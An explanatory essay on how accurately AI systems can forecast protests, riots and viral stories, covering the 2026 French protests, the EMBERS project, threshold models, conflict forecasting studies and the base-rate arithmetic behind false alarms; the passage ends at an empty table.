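# Error costs of AI systems that act early on predicted movements and viral stories

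## What does it mean to act on a predicted movement or viral story?

An emergent social phenomenon is a movement, riot, rumour or trend that arises from many people reacting to one another rather than from one person's decision. It can grow from a few posts to a crowd or a national story within days. Platforms, police forces and governments use AI systems to find such phenomena while they are still small and to estimate which will end in violence, looting or some other harm. When one of these bodies acts on that estimate before the harm has happened, it is making a preemptive intervention, such as slowing the spread of a rumour or banning a march.

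Acting early is attractive because movements and stories are easier to stop while they are small. A platform can slow a rumour with a minor change to its ranking when only a few hundred people have seen it, but has far fewer options once millions have repeated it. However, most of the evidence is still missing at that early stage.

French student protests began on 21 September 2026 outside a secondary school in Créteil, near Paris, and the yellow vests, a protest movement dating from 2018, joined them on 17 October. *France's Protests Reveal Europe's Expanding Surveillance of Dissent* (Mushro, 2026), an essay critical of police surveillance, gives the Interior Ministry's count for that day as 550,000 people at 110 marches. Looting broke out on the fringes. According to Intelligence Online's *Après le 17 octobre, la Direction nationale du renseignement territorial* (2026), the Direction nationale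 du renseignement territorial (DNRT), the police intelligence service that follows social movements, then had to explain why it had predicted a far smaller turnout. President Emmanuel Macron spoke publicly of failures of anticipation. With calls to loot circulating online, the interior minister announced a deployment of 70,000 police and gendarmes for the next day of protest, 24 October, as Public Sénat's *Mobilisation du 24 octobre* (2026) reported. These events don't measure the accuracy of any AI system, but they help explain the demand for such systems, since a service that has just failed to anticipate a riot will want earlier warnings.

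### Detecting, forecasting, acting

Public debate often runs together three tasks that can go wrong in quite different ways.

Detection means finding content or conduct that already breaks a rule. If a post urges people to loot a named shop, a reviewer can check the system's verdict by reading the post. Much police work after a riot is also detection. The Korea Times' *How are French police identifying looters?* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes more than 200 investigators comparing videos from TikTok, Instagram and Discord with security-camera footage, and a plan to use facial recognition to match police mugshots with images on social media. A mistaken match may have grave consequences for the person identified, but the looting has already happened and further evidence can show who did it.

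A forecast is a claim about something that has not happened, so rereading the posts it is based on cannot show whether it is right. A usable forecast names an event, a place, a period and a probability, for example a 20% chance of looting in central Lyon on Saturday.

Deciding whether to act on a forecast takes more than a probability. Someone also has to judge how bad the harm would be, how much the action would reduce it, and how much the action would burden people who were never going to hurt anyone. A 20% chance of violence might justify an extra patrol but fall well short of justifying a ban on the march.

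One product often does both detection and forecasting, which makes impressive figures hard to interpret. The Uzbek state news agency UZA (2026), summarising foreign press reports, writes that a video-analysis platform from the company Senai processed 4,302 videos of violence and more than 210 live streams in Paris on 17 October, and picked out messages about approaching gatherings, possible targets for looters and police movements. Finding a message that names a shop is detection, but treating that shop as a likely target is a forecast. UZA doesn't report how many of these targets were later attacked, so the figures show how much video the platform can process but not how accurate it is.

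### Who does this

Platforms act on how fast content spreads. Once a message has been through many rounds of forwarding, WhatsApp users can forward it to only one chat at a time. Encryption keeps the company from reading messages, so it uses rapid forwarding as a rough proxy for risk and limits true and false messages alike. Other platforms act on groups, as Facebook did when it took down the fast-growing group Stop the Steal after the 2020 US election.

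Police forces forecast disorder to decide where to send officers. The DNRT and the intelligence directorate of the Paris police prefecture monitor social networks, particularly TikTok, with tools from a French company, according to Intelligence Online's *Sahar, les grandes oreilles du renseignement intérieur pour surveiller TikTok* (2026). Forces had earlier bought "predictive policing" software to anticipate ordinary crime. La Quadrature du Net (2024), a French digital-rights group that wants a ban on such software, examined several French examples, including the gendarmerie's PAVED and Marseille's M-Pulse.

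Governments and companies also pay suppliers to watch for "narratives", meaning stories or claims that many accounts repeat. Cyabra's sales page, *Track Early Signals of Civil Unrest Across Digital Platforms*, promises customers that they can "detect unrest before it happens". The company's reasoning is that spikes in a narrative come before real-world backlash. Cyabra also offers to separate organic from coordinated outrage. The page gives no figures for how often its alerts are wrong or how much unrest they miss, so it is evidence only of what the company sells.

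The offer to identify who is behind an outcry is tempting to governments. After the October riots, France and Italy blamed foreign powers. Euronews' *Foreign actors exploited Europe’s riots, did not start them* (2026) found no evidence that foreign powers had started the riots, though they did exploit them. An official who confuses those who amplified an outcry with those who started it may act against the wrong people and leave the grievance unaddressed. In this case the grievances were publicly known, and CNA's *France boosts police presence, hoping to prevent repeat of riots* (2026) lists living costs and strained public services.

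General-purpose AI has also made monitoring tools easier to build. In a February 2025 threat report, OpenAI said it had banned a group of accounts, apparently run from China, that had used its models to debug code and draft sales material for a social-media monitoring tool. According to that material, the tool looked for calls to protest and passed reports on demonstrations in Western countries to Chinese security services. The claim about the customers comes only from the operators' sales pitch, and they had reason to exaggerate.

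Conflict early-warning centres work more slowly and mostly in public. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. An earlier American research project, EMBERS, issued automated forecasts of civil unrest, mainly in Latin America. These centres seldom intervene themselves. Because they put their forecasts on record before the event, outsiders can compare them with what happened, which is rarely possible with the internal scores of a police force or platform.

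### From data to action

In the definition of predictive policing used by Statewatch, a civil-liberties organisation, a computer calculates risk scores for people, groups or places, and police then concentrate preventive measures on those with high scores. These two steps are the core of the process. A fuller description has six steps, and an error can occur at any of them.

Acting on a predicted movement or viral story begins with data such as posts, videos, event pages, the growth of a group's membership and shares per hour. Some systems add records from the physical world. In July 2026 the French government proposed a three-year experiment in which police would search number-plate records for vehicle movements that suggest organised crime or car theft, outside any criminal investigation. Taurinya, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026), in *Sous-amendement n° 943*, objected that the searches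 could cover ordinary commutes, because they recur daily at fixed hours, and any trip that people make together in several cars. They proposed a limit of one month, which the National Assembly rejected. This is an opposition party's account of a government plan, and the plan concerned crime rather than protest, but the same concern applies to data about protests. People who agree online on a place and time may be preparing a riot, a concert or a peaceful march, and the early data look much the same in each case.

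A model then turns the data into a score, which may be a probability or just a rank. Developers usually train the model on past cases with known outcomes, so that it learns which early patterns came before trouble. Errors in the record of past trouble therefore carry over into the score. The score also depends on the assumption that future movements will resemble past ones.

The next step is to set a threshold, the score above which someone acts. The system flags any case above it as likely to lead to harm. Choosing the threshold is a policy decision, even when an engineer makes it. A lower threshold catches more dangerous cases but also flags more harmless ones. For a given model and dataset, changing the threshold cannot both catch more dangerous cases and flag fewer harmless ones.

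In most systems a person reviews the flag. La Quadrature du Net describes predictive policing software as semi-automated decision support. According to the photo agency Hans Lucas' *Les 30 000 caméras de la préfecture de police*, the Paris police prefect says an officer always analyses alerts from the city's algorithmic cameras. How much protection this review gives depends on how often officers overrule the system, how much time they have, and whether they have information the system lacked. Reviewers who see only flagged cases can dismiss false alarms, but they cannot catch a dangerous case that scored below the threshold.

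Someone then chooses what action to take, if any, and finally the organisation records the case. A useful record includes the score, the threshold at the time, the reviewer's decision, any action and its timing, and what happened afterwards. The organisation also needs to record unflagged cases, because it can't count the ones it missed from flagged cases alone, although it can count its false alarms, at least in principle.

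### From watching to arrest

The mildest response is to watch, as when analysts follow a group's public posts without the group noticing. But watching can be far more intrusive than that. Mushro cites the research group Citizen Lab's finding that at least 65 people connected with the Catalan independence movement were targets of spyware.

On a platform, the next option is friction, an extra step or limit that slows sharing, such as WhatsApp's cap on forwarding or a prompt asking whether the user has read the article. Reduced distribution goes further. The post stays up, but the ranking system shows it to fewer people, and its author may never find out, which makes the measure hard to contest. A circuit breaker temporarily limits the distribution of fast-growing content while people review it. A label leaves the post up but adds a warning or context that everyone can see. Removal deletes the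 post, group or tool. In 2019 the software-hosting site GitHub took down the app of Tsunami Democràtic, a Catalan protest movement, after Spain's Guardia Civil asked it to. The app sent members the location of each action shortly before it started, so removing it interfered with the movement's ability to assemble as well as its speech.

The mildest offline measure is police deployment, which can range from a few officers at a station to a much larger operation. RTL's *Un problème de mobilité réel* (2026) reported that the French plan for 24 October included armoured vehicles, elite units, soldiers from Sentinelle (the army's domestic security operation) and bans on demonstrations. A ban affects everyone who meant to march, including the great majority who would not have damaged anything. Arrest, the most severe measure, takes away a particular person's liberty.

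Severity also depends on how easily someone can undo the action. A platform can restore a post's distribution in seconds, but this does little good if the post is about an event that is already over. Similarly, if the authorities ban a march planned for Saturday, lifting the ban on Monday is largely too late.

### Counting the errors

A false alarm is a flag on something that would not have led to harm, and a miss is a failure to flag something that did. The table sorts 100 imaginary online groups, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic.

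| | Would have led to harm | Would not have led to harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 8 correct flags | 8 false alarms |
| **Not flagged** | 2 misses | 82 correctly left alone |

The base rate is the share of all cases that would lead to harm if nobody acted (here 10 of 100, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that would have led to harm (8 of 16, or 50%). Recall is the share of harmful cases that the system flags (8 of 10, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (8 of 90, or about 9%).

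People often confuse the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless groups that are flagged, with the share of flags that are false. In this small table, the system flags only 9% of the harmless groups, yet half of its flags are wrong. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 9% figure, even though an officer who has to act on the flags would be acting on a false one half the time.

A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often harm occurs, so that about 10% of the cases it scores at 10% turn out harmful. A system can rank cases in the right order and still be badly calibrated, for instance if only 5% of the cases it scores at 40% turn out harmful. Calibration matters to anyone weighing the probability of harm against the downsides of acting.

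All these measures require ground truth, the outcome used to check the forecast. The table can be filled in only if that outcome is known, because its columns sort groups by what would have happened if nobody had acted. After an actual intervention, this is often unknown. France had a huge police deployment in place on 24 October, so no one can observe what would have happened that day without it.

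There may be no reliable ground truth for checking a prediction, for three reasons. The intervention may prevent the predicted outcome, so nothing happens whether the forecast was correct or a false alarm. Outcomes may be recorded only where someone looks for them, as when police record more offences in the districts they patrol most. And people may disagree about what counts as harm.

The last of these arises even when the facts are known. "Riot" is not an offence in French criminal law, so researchers who studied the French riots of 2023 for IERDJ (2026), a French institute for research on law and justice, had to choose 20 sets of offences to represent one. A different choice would have given a different number of riots to predict. The difficulty is greater with Tsunami Democràtic, a movement that shut down Barcelona's airport and blocked a motorway for 30 hours. Its manifesto committed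 it to nonviolence, while the Guardia Civil called it a criminal organisation that promoted terrorist attacks. A terrorism investigation lasted almost five years and ended in July 2024 because of a procedural ruling, without a conviction. An early flag on the movement would be scored as correct if a closed airport counts as harm, but if the flag was meant to predict terrorism, there is no verdict to score it against.

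## How well can movements and viral stories be predicted?

People decide whether to join a protest or share a story partly by watching what others do, so the outcome can depend on small details that a forecaster is unlikely to observe. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the best-known demonstration in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978).

### Joining thresholds and hidden opinions

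Imagine 100 people in a square. Each has a joining threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. (This is unrelated to the threshold on a risk score.) One person has a joining threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

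If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the same window breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would probably blame the full riot on a crowd of radicals and the broken window on one disturbed troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

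Let F(r) be the number of people whose joining threshold is r or lower. If r people are rioting now, F(r) people will be rioting at the next step, and growth stops at the first r for which F(r) = r. In the original crowd, F(r) is r + 1 until everyone has joined, so the riot spreads to the whole crowd. After the change, F(1) = 1, so growth stops with one person rioting.

Granovetter found the same sensitivity in less artificial crowds. He gave 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25, then varied how widely the thresholds spread. The riot stops at around six people when the standard deviation is just below about 12.2, but nearly everyone joins when it is just above. The model doesn't show how often real crowds come this close to a tipping point, and many surely don't. But to predict what a crowd that is close will do, a forecaster would need to measure people's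 willingness to riot more precisely than any survey can.

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article on the fall of communism in eastern Europe, the economist Timur Kuran explained why even a rough measurement may be impossible. He argued that people under a repressive government hide what they really want, which he called preference falsification. Someone who detests the regime may still march in its parades, without knowing how many of the neighbours are pretending too. Opposition can grow for years with little outward sign. Then some small event leads a few people to speak out, which makes it safer for others to follow, and a government that looked stable falls within weeks. Kuran cited a survey that asked East Germans, a few months after the Berlin Wall came down, whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier. 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise, and only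 5% gave an unqualified yes.

Preference falsification, in which people hide their real views in public, is a problem for any system that reads social media, because posts are public statements. Kuran also argued that revolutions look far more predictable afterwards, when people who kept quiet have good reason to say they were always opponents. A model that learns from such accounts may learn warning signs that nobody could have seen at the time. Preference falsification is presumably weaker in a democracy, and the grievances behind the French protests of 2026 were well known, but the police intelligence service still badly underestimated the turnout on 17 October.

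### Experiments on popularity

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested whether the same songs would become hits if history were rerun, which nobody can do with a revolution. They built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split among eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and started with zero downloads.

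Seeing other people's choices made the hits bigger and harder to predict. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs, as judged by participants who saw no download counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but most songs could end up almost anywhere. Watts later wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* that the song "Lockdown" ranked 26th of 48 among the independent listeners, first in one social world and 40th in another.

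The experiment is strong evidence because the worlds differed only in their visitors, who were assigned at random. Even with more information about the songs, a forecaster could not have predicted in which world "Lockdown" would become a hit. Downloading a free song is a much smaller decision than joining a riot, so the size of the effect may be different for protests.

A forecaster can do better by waiting until a story has begun to spread. Justin Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Can Cascades Be Predicted?* (2014), using about 150,000 Facebook photos that users had reshared at least five times. Their model predicted which cascades, or chains of reshares from a single post, would reach the median final size for cascades that had already grown as large. This meant roughly doubling in size. About half of the cascades do so, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After five reshares,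 the model was right about 80% of the time, and its accuracy rose when it was given more of the cascade. The speed of the early reshares was the most useful predictor.

This is a good result, but it covers only a single doubling. A photo with five reshares must double ten times to pass 5,000, and if half of the cascades at each stage double again, only about one in a thousand gets that far. Predicting whether a rumour will reach millions, which is what a platform may worry about, is much harder than the prediction Cheng and colleagues tested.

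In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Travis Martin and colleagues tried to predict how widely tweets would spread before anyone had shared them. They used hundreds of millions of tweets, with details of the content, the author and the author's earlier tweets. Their best models explained less than half of the variation in cascade size, and most of that explanatory power came from how well the author's earlier posts had done. They then simulated the spread of posts on an artificial network to find out whether better data would help. Near-perfect prediction was possible only if all posts were about equally catchy and the forecaster knew exactly how catchy they were. Small errors in that estimate, or small differences between posts, considerably reduced the best possible accuracy. They concluded that the realistic limit was not far above what they had already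 achieved.

Together, the Facebook and Twitter studies suggest that watching a story spread is the main way to improve forecasts of viral stories. This is a problem for preemptive intervention, because the platform has fewer options as the story spreads.

### EMBERS, a public test on protests

EMBERS remains the most thorough public test of automated protest forecasting. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, paid for it through a contract of over $15 million, according to Virginia Tech's project brochure *EMBERS*. From November 2012 the system covered ten Latin American countries and emailed about 40 warnings a day without a person checking them first. Each warning predicted a protest's date, city, group and reason, and gave a probability.

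*‘Beating the News’ with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes five models that ran in parallel and another program that removed duplicates and suppressed warnings that looked weak. The table gives each model's average quality score for one month, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Model | What it reads | How it produces a warning | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned protest | News, blogs, tweets, Facebook event pages | Finds phrases such as "plan to strike" next to a future date | 2.76 |
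| Volume-based | Tweets, news, exchange rates, event databases, use of the Tor anonymity network | Estimates the probability of unrest from daily counts of keywords and other indicators | 2.88 |
| Dynamic query expansion | Tweets | Starts from words such as "protest" and picks up the new terms that appear with them | 2.97 |
| Cascades | Tweets | Measures how a topic passes from user to user and forecasts protest on the next day | 3.0 |
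| Baseline | Past protests | Repeats combinations of place, group, cause and weekday that occurred at least twice in three months | 3.0 |

EMBERS's warnings were scored independently, against a list of actual protests that analysts at MITRE, a separate research organisation, compiled from newspapers. Each warning was paired with at most one protest and given a quality score out of four, with up to one point each for the date, the place, the type of protest and the group. For example, EMBERS warned on 27 December 2013 that an ethnic group would protest in Quito on 4 January over energy and resources. The protest took place on 2 January, and a newspaper reported it on 5 January. The two-day error reduced the date score to 5/7, or about 0.71, so the warning would earn about 3.7 points if everything else was right.

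Across all ten countries, EMBERS had an average quality score of 3.11 and an average lead time of 8.8 days. Its average precision was 0.69, meaning about seven in ten warnings matched a protest, and its average recall was 0.82, meaning about eight in ten protests had a matching warning. Results varied widely by country. In Brazil the system caught every protest on the list, but more than half of its warnings matched no protest. In Colombia 94% of warnings were right, but the system missed 41% of protests.

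Lead time is the time from the warning to the newspaper report, not to the protest, so the Quito warning counts as nine days early although the protest was only six days away. The basic matching rule required only the same country and a date within seven days, so a match doesn't mean that EMBERS had the right city. Most importantly, the precision of 0.69 is the share of warnings that matched a protest, harmful or not. Most protests harm nobody, so a police force that treated every EMBERS warning as a sign of danger would be wrong far more often than three times in ten.

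The fairest test of EMBERS's skill is to compare it with a simple model that only repeats the rate of protests over the past three months. Between September and December 2013, that model scored between 2.44 and 2.52, while EMBERS scored between 3.12 and 3.26. EMBERS was clearly better, but anyone could have earned most of its points by assuming that the next month would look like the last few. EMBERS's own baseline model, which also ignores all news and social media, scored as high as any of its other four models, though it only tries to predict protests that have already become routine.

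*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports further progress. By its 36th month the system had a quality score of 3.4, a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79, with an average lead time of almost ten days. Social media mainly helped the system catch more events, and recall fell by a third without Twitter and Facebook. Lead time fell by more than half when the system used only social media, because organisers often announce protests in the traditional media first.

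### Announced protests and sudden ones

Muthiah and colleagues explain the results by asking whether a forecaster can know the cause and the timing of a protest in advance. Unions and parties announce their marches, so both are known, and EMBERS did best on these. Some protests recur on a fixed day, such as those held by the mothers of people who disappeared under Argentina's military dictatorship. Spontaneous protests have a familiar cause but no predictable date, because they follow a trigger such as a video of police brutality. The researchers thought it might not be feasible at all to forecast the beginnings of events such as the sudden rise of the Islamic State.

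Brazil's protests of June 2013 were spontaneous. They began over a rise in bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais and grew into the largest in the country's recent history. In 2014, Ramakrishnan and colleagues presented them as a successful forecast by the EMBERS system. Two years later, Muthiah and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the earlier paper, listed the onset among the system's misses. EMBERS had forecast the protests' growth and geographical spread, but not their start. About 68% of its warnings in that period came from the planned-protest model, so it was largely detecting announcements of further marches by an existing movement.

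For preemptive intervention, failing to predict the start of the protests matters more than predicting them successfully later. A government hardly needs software to detect a movement once hundreds of thousands of people are on the streets. An early warning is useful in the days before, when the bus fare was one grievance among many and most such grievances were going to lead to nothing. Muthiah and colleagues also describe the difficulty of distinguishing events that set off a protest from those that don't.

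Other misses had more ordinary causes. In early 2015 the team replaced the software that reads dates and translated its Spanish rules into Portuguese. The translated rules worked so poorly that EMBERS missed a surge of protest in Brazil that March. EMBERS also underestimated the marches in Mexico on 1 December 2014, partly because protesters wrote the date as the hashtag #1Dmx. Engineers can fix errors like these, and they fixed the Brazilian one.

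They could find such causes because EMBERS kept an audit trail. The system archived all incoming data and recorded each processing step, so analysts could open any warning and see which models had produced it and from which messages, with the relevant passages highlighted. A warning could still be wrong even when its origins were fully documented. Few commercial monitoring tools offer outsiders a comparable record.

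In discussing the ethics of their system, Muthiah and colleagues say they regard protest as useful to a democracy, because people who give up a day to march reveal how much they care about an issue in a way that polls don't. A government that has a forecast of a protest could address the grievance first and spare everyone the disruption. The researchers accept that both democratic and undemocratic governments could abuse such forecasts, but they want accountable institutions rather than a ban on the research. They also suggest that forecasts could help a dictatorship give way peacefully by showing its leaders what citizens really think.

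That last argument is hard to reconcile with Kuran's. If citizens hide their opinions, a system that reads their public posts will miss much of what they think. Police can also use the same warning as a minister to find where a grievance is strongest, and nothing in the forecast makes a concession more likely than a crackdown.

### Forecasts of conflict since 2025

Most recent research concerns armed conflict rather than protest, and it repeatedly finds that the best predictor of next month's violence is last month's violence. Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, forecast monthly deaths in about 50 countries from 2018 to 2024. A model that used only past deaths had an average error of 0.572 on a logarithmic scale. Adding national income, population, type of government and ethnic composition reduced the error to 0.571, which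 was not a statistically significant improvement. A model that relied mainly on those characteristics had an error of 0.742.

Their explanation is that recent violence affects what happens next. An attack provokes retaliation, armed groups need time to regroup, and both sides react to what has just happened, whereas national income barely changes from month to month. But they included only countries with at least 50 months of recorded deaths, and they acknowledge that the result may not hold for the start of conflict in a peaceful country, where there is no recent violence to learn from.

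Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, found the same limit when they forecast communal violence in West Africa in squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres. Data on climate and government improved the forecasts only when the model excluded past conflict. They note that past violence cannot predict newly emerging conflict, which is rare but critical. In a related study, *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) conclude that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out.

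Better models do improve forecasts. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents a neural network that outperforms the 2020 version of the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System on its main accuracy measure for all three types of violence tested. The network extracts more from the record of past conflict, its only input. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) takes a similar approach with a different method and outperforms the part of the older system that uses conflict history. Over 36 months, however, the older system's best combination of models, which uses hundreds more features, still performs better. Data other than conflict history may therefore matter more in forecasts over longer periods than Chadefaux and Schincariol found in forecasts for the next month.

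*Listening to the Digital Pulse of Dissent* (Oswald, 2026) uses search and Wikipedia data to try to detect the start of unrest more directly. Oswald observes that models built on past violence tend to predict calm until the violence has begun. He added Google searches and Wikipedia page views in seven languages to forecasts of conflict, and used edits to 48 politically sensitive Wikipedia topics, such as censorship and women's rights, to forecast protests in 93 autocracies. Combining online activity with past events often produced the best forecasts for both conflict and protests, and it made the conflict forecasts less cautious.

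This is encouraging, though a rise in online attention is ambiguous. Oswald points out that searches for a country may rise because of a football World Cup. They may also rise because newspapers are already reporting a crisis, in which case the data only confirm what everyone has already been warned about. His forecasts are also monthly and cover whole countries or, for conflict in Africa, provinces, which is much less specific than predicting a riot in a particular city on a particular day.

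A World Bank project used a still wider range of data, including satellite images, news, social media and prices. In *AI for Social Risk Forecasting and Explanation*, Mahony, Vemuru and colleagues (2026) report accuracies of 63–76% for changes in conflict in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often conflict stayed the same, which the abstract doesn't say. If it stayed the same in 70% of the periods tested, a model that always predicted no change would be 70% accurate.

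Forecasts of roadblocks in Bolivia are closer to the subject of protest. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026) combined the seasonal pattern of past roadblocks with an analysis of news headlines and tested the resulting model on 1,762 days. It measured how well the model ranks days by risk using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen day with a roadblock gets a higher risk than a randomly chosen day without one. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the next day, the model scored 0.677, below the 0.704 of a standard statistical method that uses only past roadblocks. The news did make the model's stated probabilities more accurate, and it helped the model rank days better than the standard method five and six days ahead, though not seven.

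At the threshold the researchers report for next-day forecasts, the model caught 78% of roadblock days, and 51% of its warnings were correct. But Bolivia had roadblocks on about 41% of days, so warning every day would have caught all of them and been correct 41% of the time. The model flagged 1,102 days, including just over half of the days without roadblocks. These figures somewhat overstate its performance because the researchers chose the threshold on the same data they used for the test.

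### Tests of language models

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested how well two large language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, could predict whether deaths in armed conflict would rise to more than 130% of their recent level over the next 30 days. The test covered 660 cases in 22 countries, and deaths rose that much in 132 of the cases. Nemkova scored the answers with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high.

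GPT-4o scored 0.333, the same as a rule that always answers yes, and Llama scored 0.374. A simple statistical model given eleven figures about recent violence, but not the country, scored 0.402. The language models' predictions seemed to depend mostly on the country rather than the month. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven conflicts with the least English-language news coverage, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, missing all five that occurred there. When Nemkova added recent counts of violent events to the question, both language models did worse overall.

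The comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage. In the main test they received only the country's name and the dates, while the statistical model had current data. In the version with event counts, they received three monthly totals and no figures for deaths. Both language models date from 2024, and Nemkova did not test models that reason at length or search the news. Her results are a good reason not to rely on older chatbots to predict conflict, but they provide little evidence about what the best current systems can do.

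AI systems have become very strong general forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several now match superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. ForecastBench is an ongoing test. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and a system from Cassi now ranks above the superforecasters on these. The rest come from data series on subjects such as the economy, share prices and armed conflict.

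How much this means for unrest is in dispute. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that many of the questions, such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are of little use to decision-makers. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examines market questions, on which forecasters receive the current market price. None of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 was reliably better than that price once he allowed for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters hadn't beaten it either, so his result doesn't undermine the claim that AI has caught up with them. But it suggests that a forecaster can score well by copying a good existing forecast such as a market price, and there is no market price for a protest movement that nobody has noticed yet.

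### Can forecasts of onsets keep improving?

It is reasonable to be optimistic about prediction. EMBERS improved year after year, newer models extract more from the same conflict data, and AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters very quickly. Mittermaier and colleagues add that some of what looks like chance in conflict may be missing data, for instance about the motives of the main actors. A system that reads every local news outlet and messaging channel in the local language might pick up many triggers that EMBERS missed, and would at least recognize #1Dmx as a date.

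The argument for a limit on prediction is that forecasters can't get some of the information they need. In Granovetter's crowd, the forecaster needs to know how one particular person will react to one broken window, and that person may not know either. Kuran's citizens deliberately hide their opinions. In the music experiment, identical songs and similar listeners produced different hits, so there was nothing in advance that could have identified them. More computing power doesn't solve any of these problems. More intrusive surveillance might reveal some hidden opinions, but people who know that someone is watching them have more reason to hide what they think.

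These positions are more compatible than they first appear. A forecaster who can't say which bus fare increase will start a revolt may still be able to give a useful probability, such as a 3% risk this month rather than 1%. Forecasts of where unrest is likely, and of how a visible movement will develop, will probably continue to improve. There is much less reason, on the evidence, to expect confident forecasts of which small group or local grievance will grow, and the earliest interventions depend on those forecasts.

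A direct test would score forecasts only on the first outbreak in places that had been quiet. The closest to this is a separate evaluation of EMBERS on surprising events, defined as protests far more numerous than the previous three months would suggest. EMBERS caught more of these than the simple model did. But the evaluation counted every protest in a surprising month, and its list of those months includes both June and July 2013 for Brazil. A system could therefore miss the first days of an uprising and still score well on the weeks that followed.

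## Why are most alarms false when the harm is rare?

Imagine a platform that hosts 10,000 fast-growing groups in one month. If nobody acted, 20 of them would lead to serious offline harm, such as arson or injuries, a base rate of 0.2%. The platform uses a classifier to sort dangerous groups from harmless ones. It flags 90% of the dangerous groups (its recall) and 5% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). These numbers are illustrative and probably overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the beginnings of unrest are hard to forecast.

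The classifier flags 18 of the 20 dangerous groups and 499 of the 9,980 harmless ones, so only 18 of its 517 flags are correct, a precision of about 3.5%. If the platform acted on every flag, it would act against about 28 harmless groups for each dangerous one.

Most alarms are false even though the classifier works as described. It leaves 95% of harmless groups alone, but there are 499 harmless groups for every dangerous one, so it wrongly flags about 25 harmless groups for each dangerous group.

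### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer. The probability that a flagged group is dangerous is

P(harm | flag) = P(flag | harm) × P(harm) / P(flag)

Here P(flag | harm) is the recall and P(harm) is the base rate. Flags come from both dangerous and harmless groups, so P(flag) is the sum of two parts, and the formula becomes

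precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With the platform's numbers, precision is 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.0499), or about 3.5%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses this formula to show that precision falls towards zero as an event becomes rarer, unless the false-alarm rate falls with it.

The calculation is easier with odds. Before the classifier runs, the odds that a given group is dangerous are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the classifier flags a dangerous group than a harmless one, which is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 18 to 499 after a flag, which is the same probability as before, 18 in 517.

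For half of the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio must be 499 rather than 18. At 90% recall, this requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.18%, or 18 false alarms a month instead of 499. Improving only recall would hardly help, because a classifier that caught all 20 dangerous groups at the original 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 3.9%.

### Scores that hide the problem

The classifier sorts 9,499 of the 10,000 groups correctly, so the platform's supplier could truthfully call it 95% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate.

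Ulfelder (2011), in *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, gave a similar example for civil war. Suppose that civil war breaks out in five of 150 countries each year. A forecaster who always says "no war" is right 97% of the time. A model that correctly classifies 80% of the countries heading for war and 80% of those staying at peace would flag 33 countries, of which four would go to war. Ulfelder considered that level of accuracy about the state of the art at the time. Even a model that was right about 95% of each group, which he didn't expect to see in his lifetime, would flag 12 countries and be wrong about seven of them.

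Researchers often prefer the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, the measure used in the Bolivian roadblock study. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Recall depends only on the harmful cases and the false-alarm rate only on the harmless ones, so the curve stays the same however rare the harm is. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) demonstrates this with two sets of cases, one with 50% positives and the other with 5%. The AUC is 0.934 for both, but average precision, a summary of precision across all levels of recall, falls from 0.918 to 0.463.

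A precision-recall curve shows the difference by plotting precision against recall as the threshold changes. The table gives four points on such a curve for the platform. They are calculated for a classifier with an AUC of about 0.98, assuming that the risk scores of dangerous and harmless groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| Recall | Dangerous groups flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
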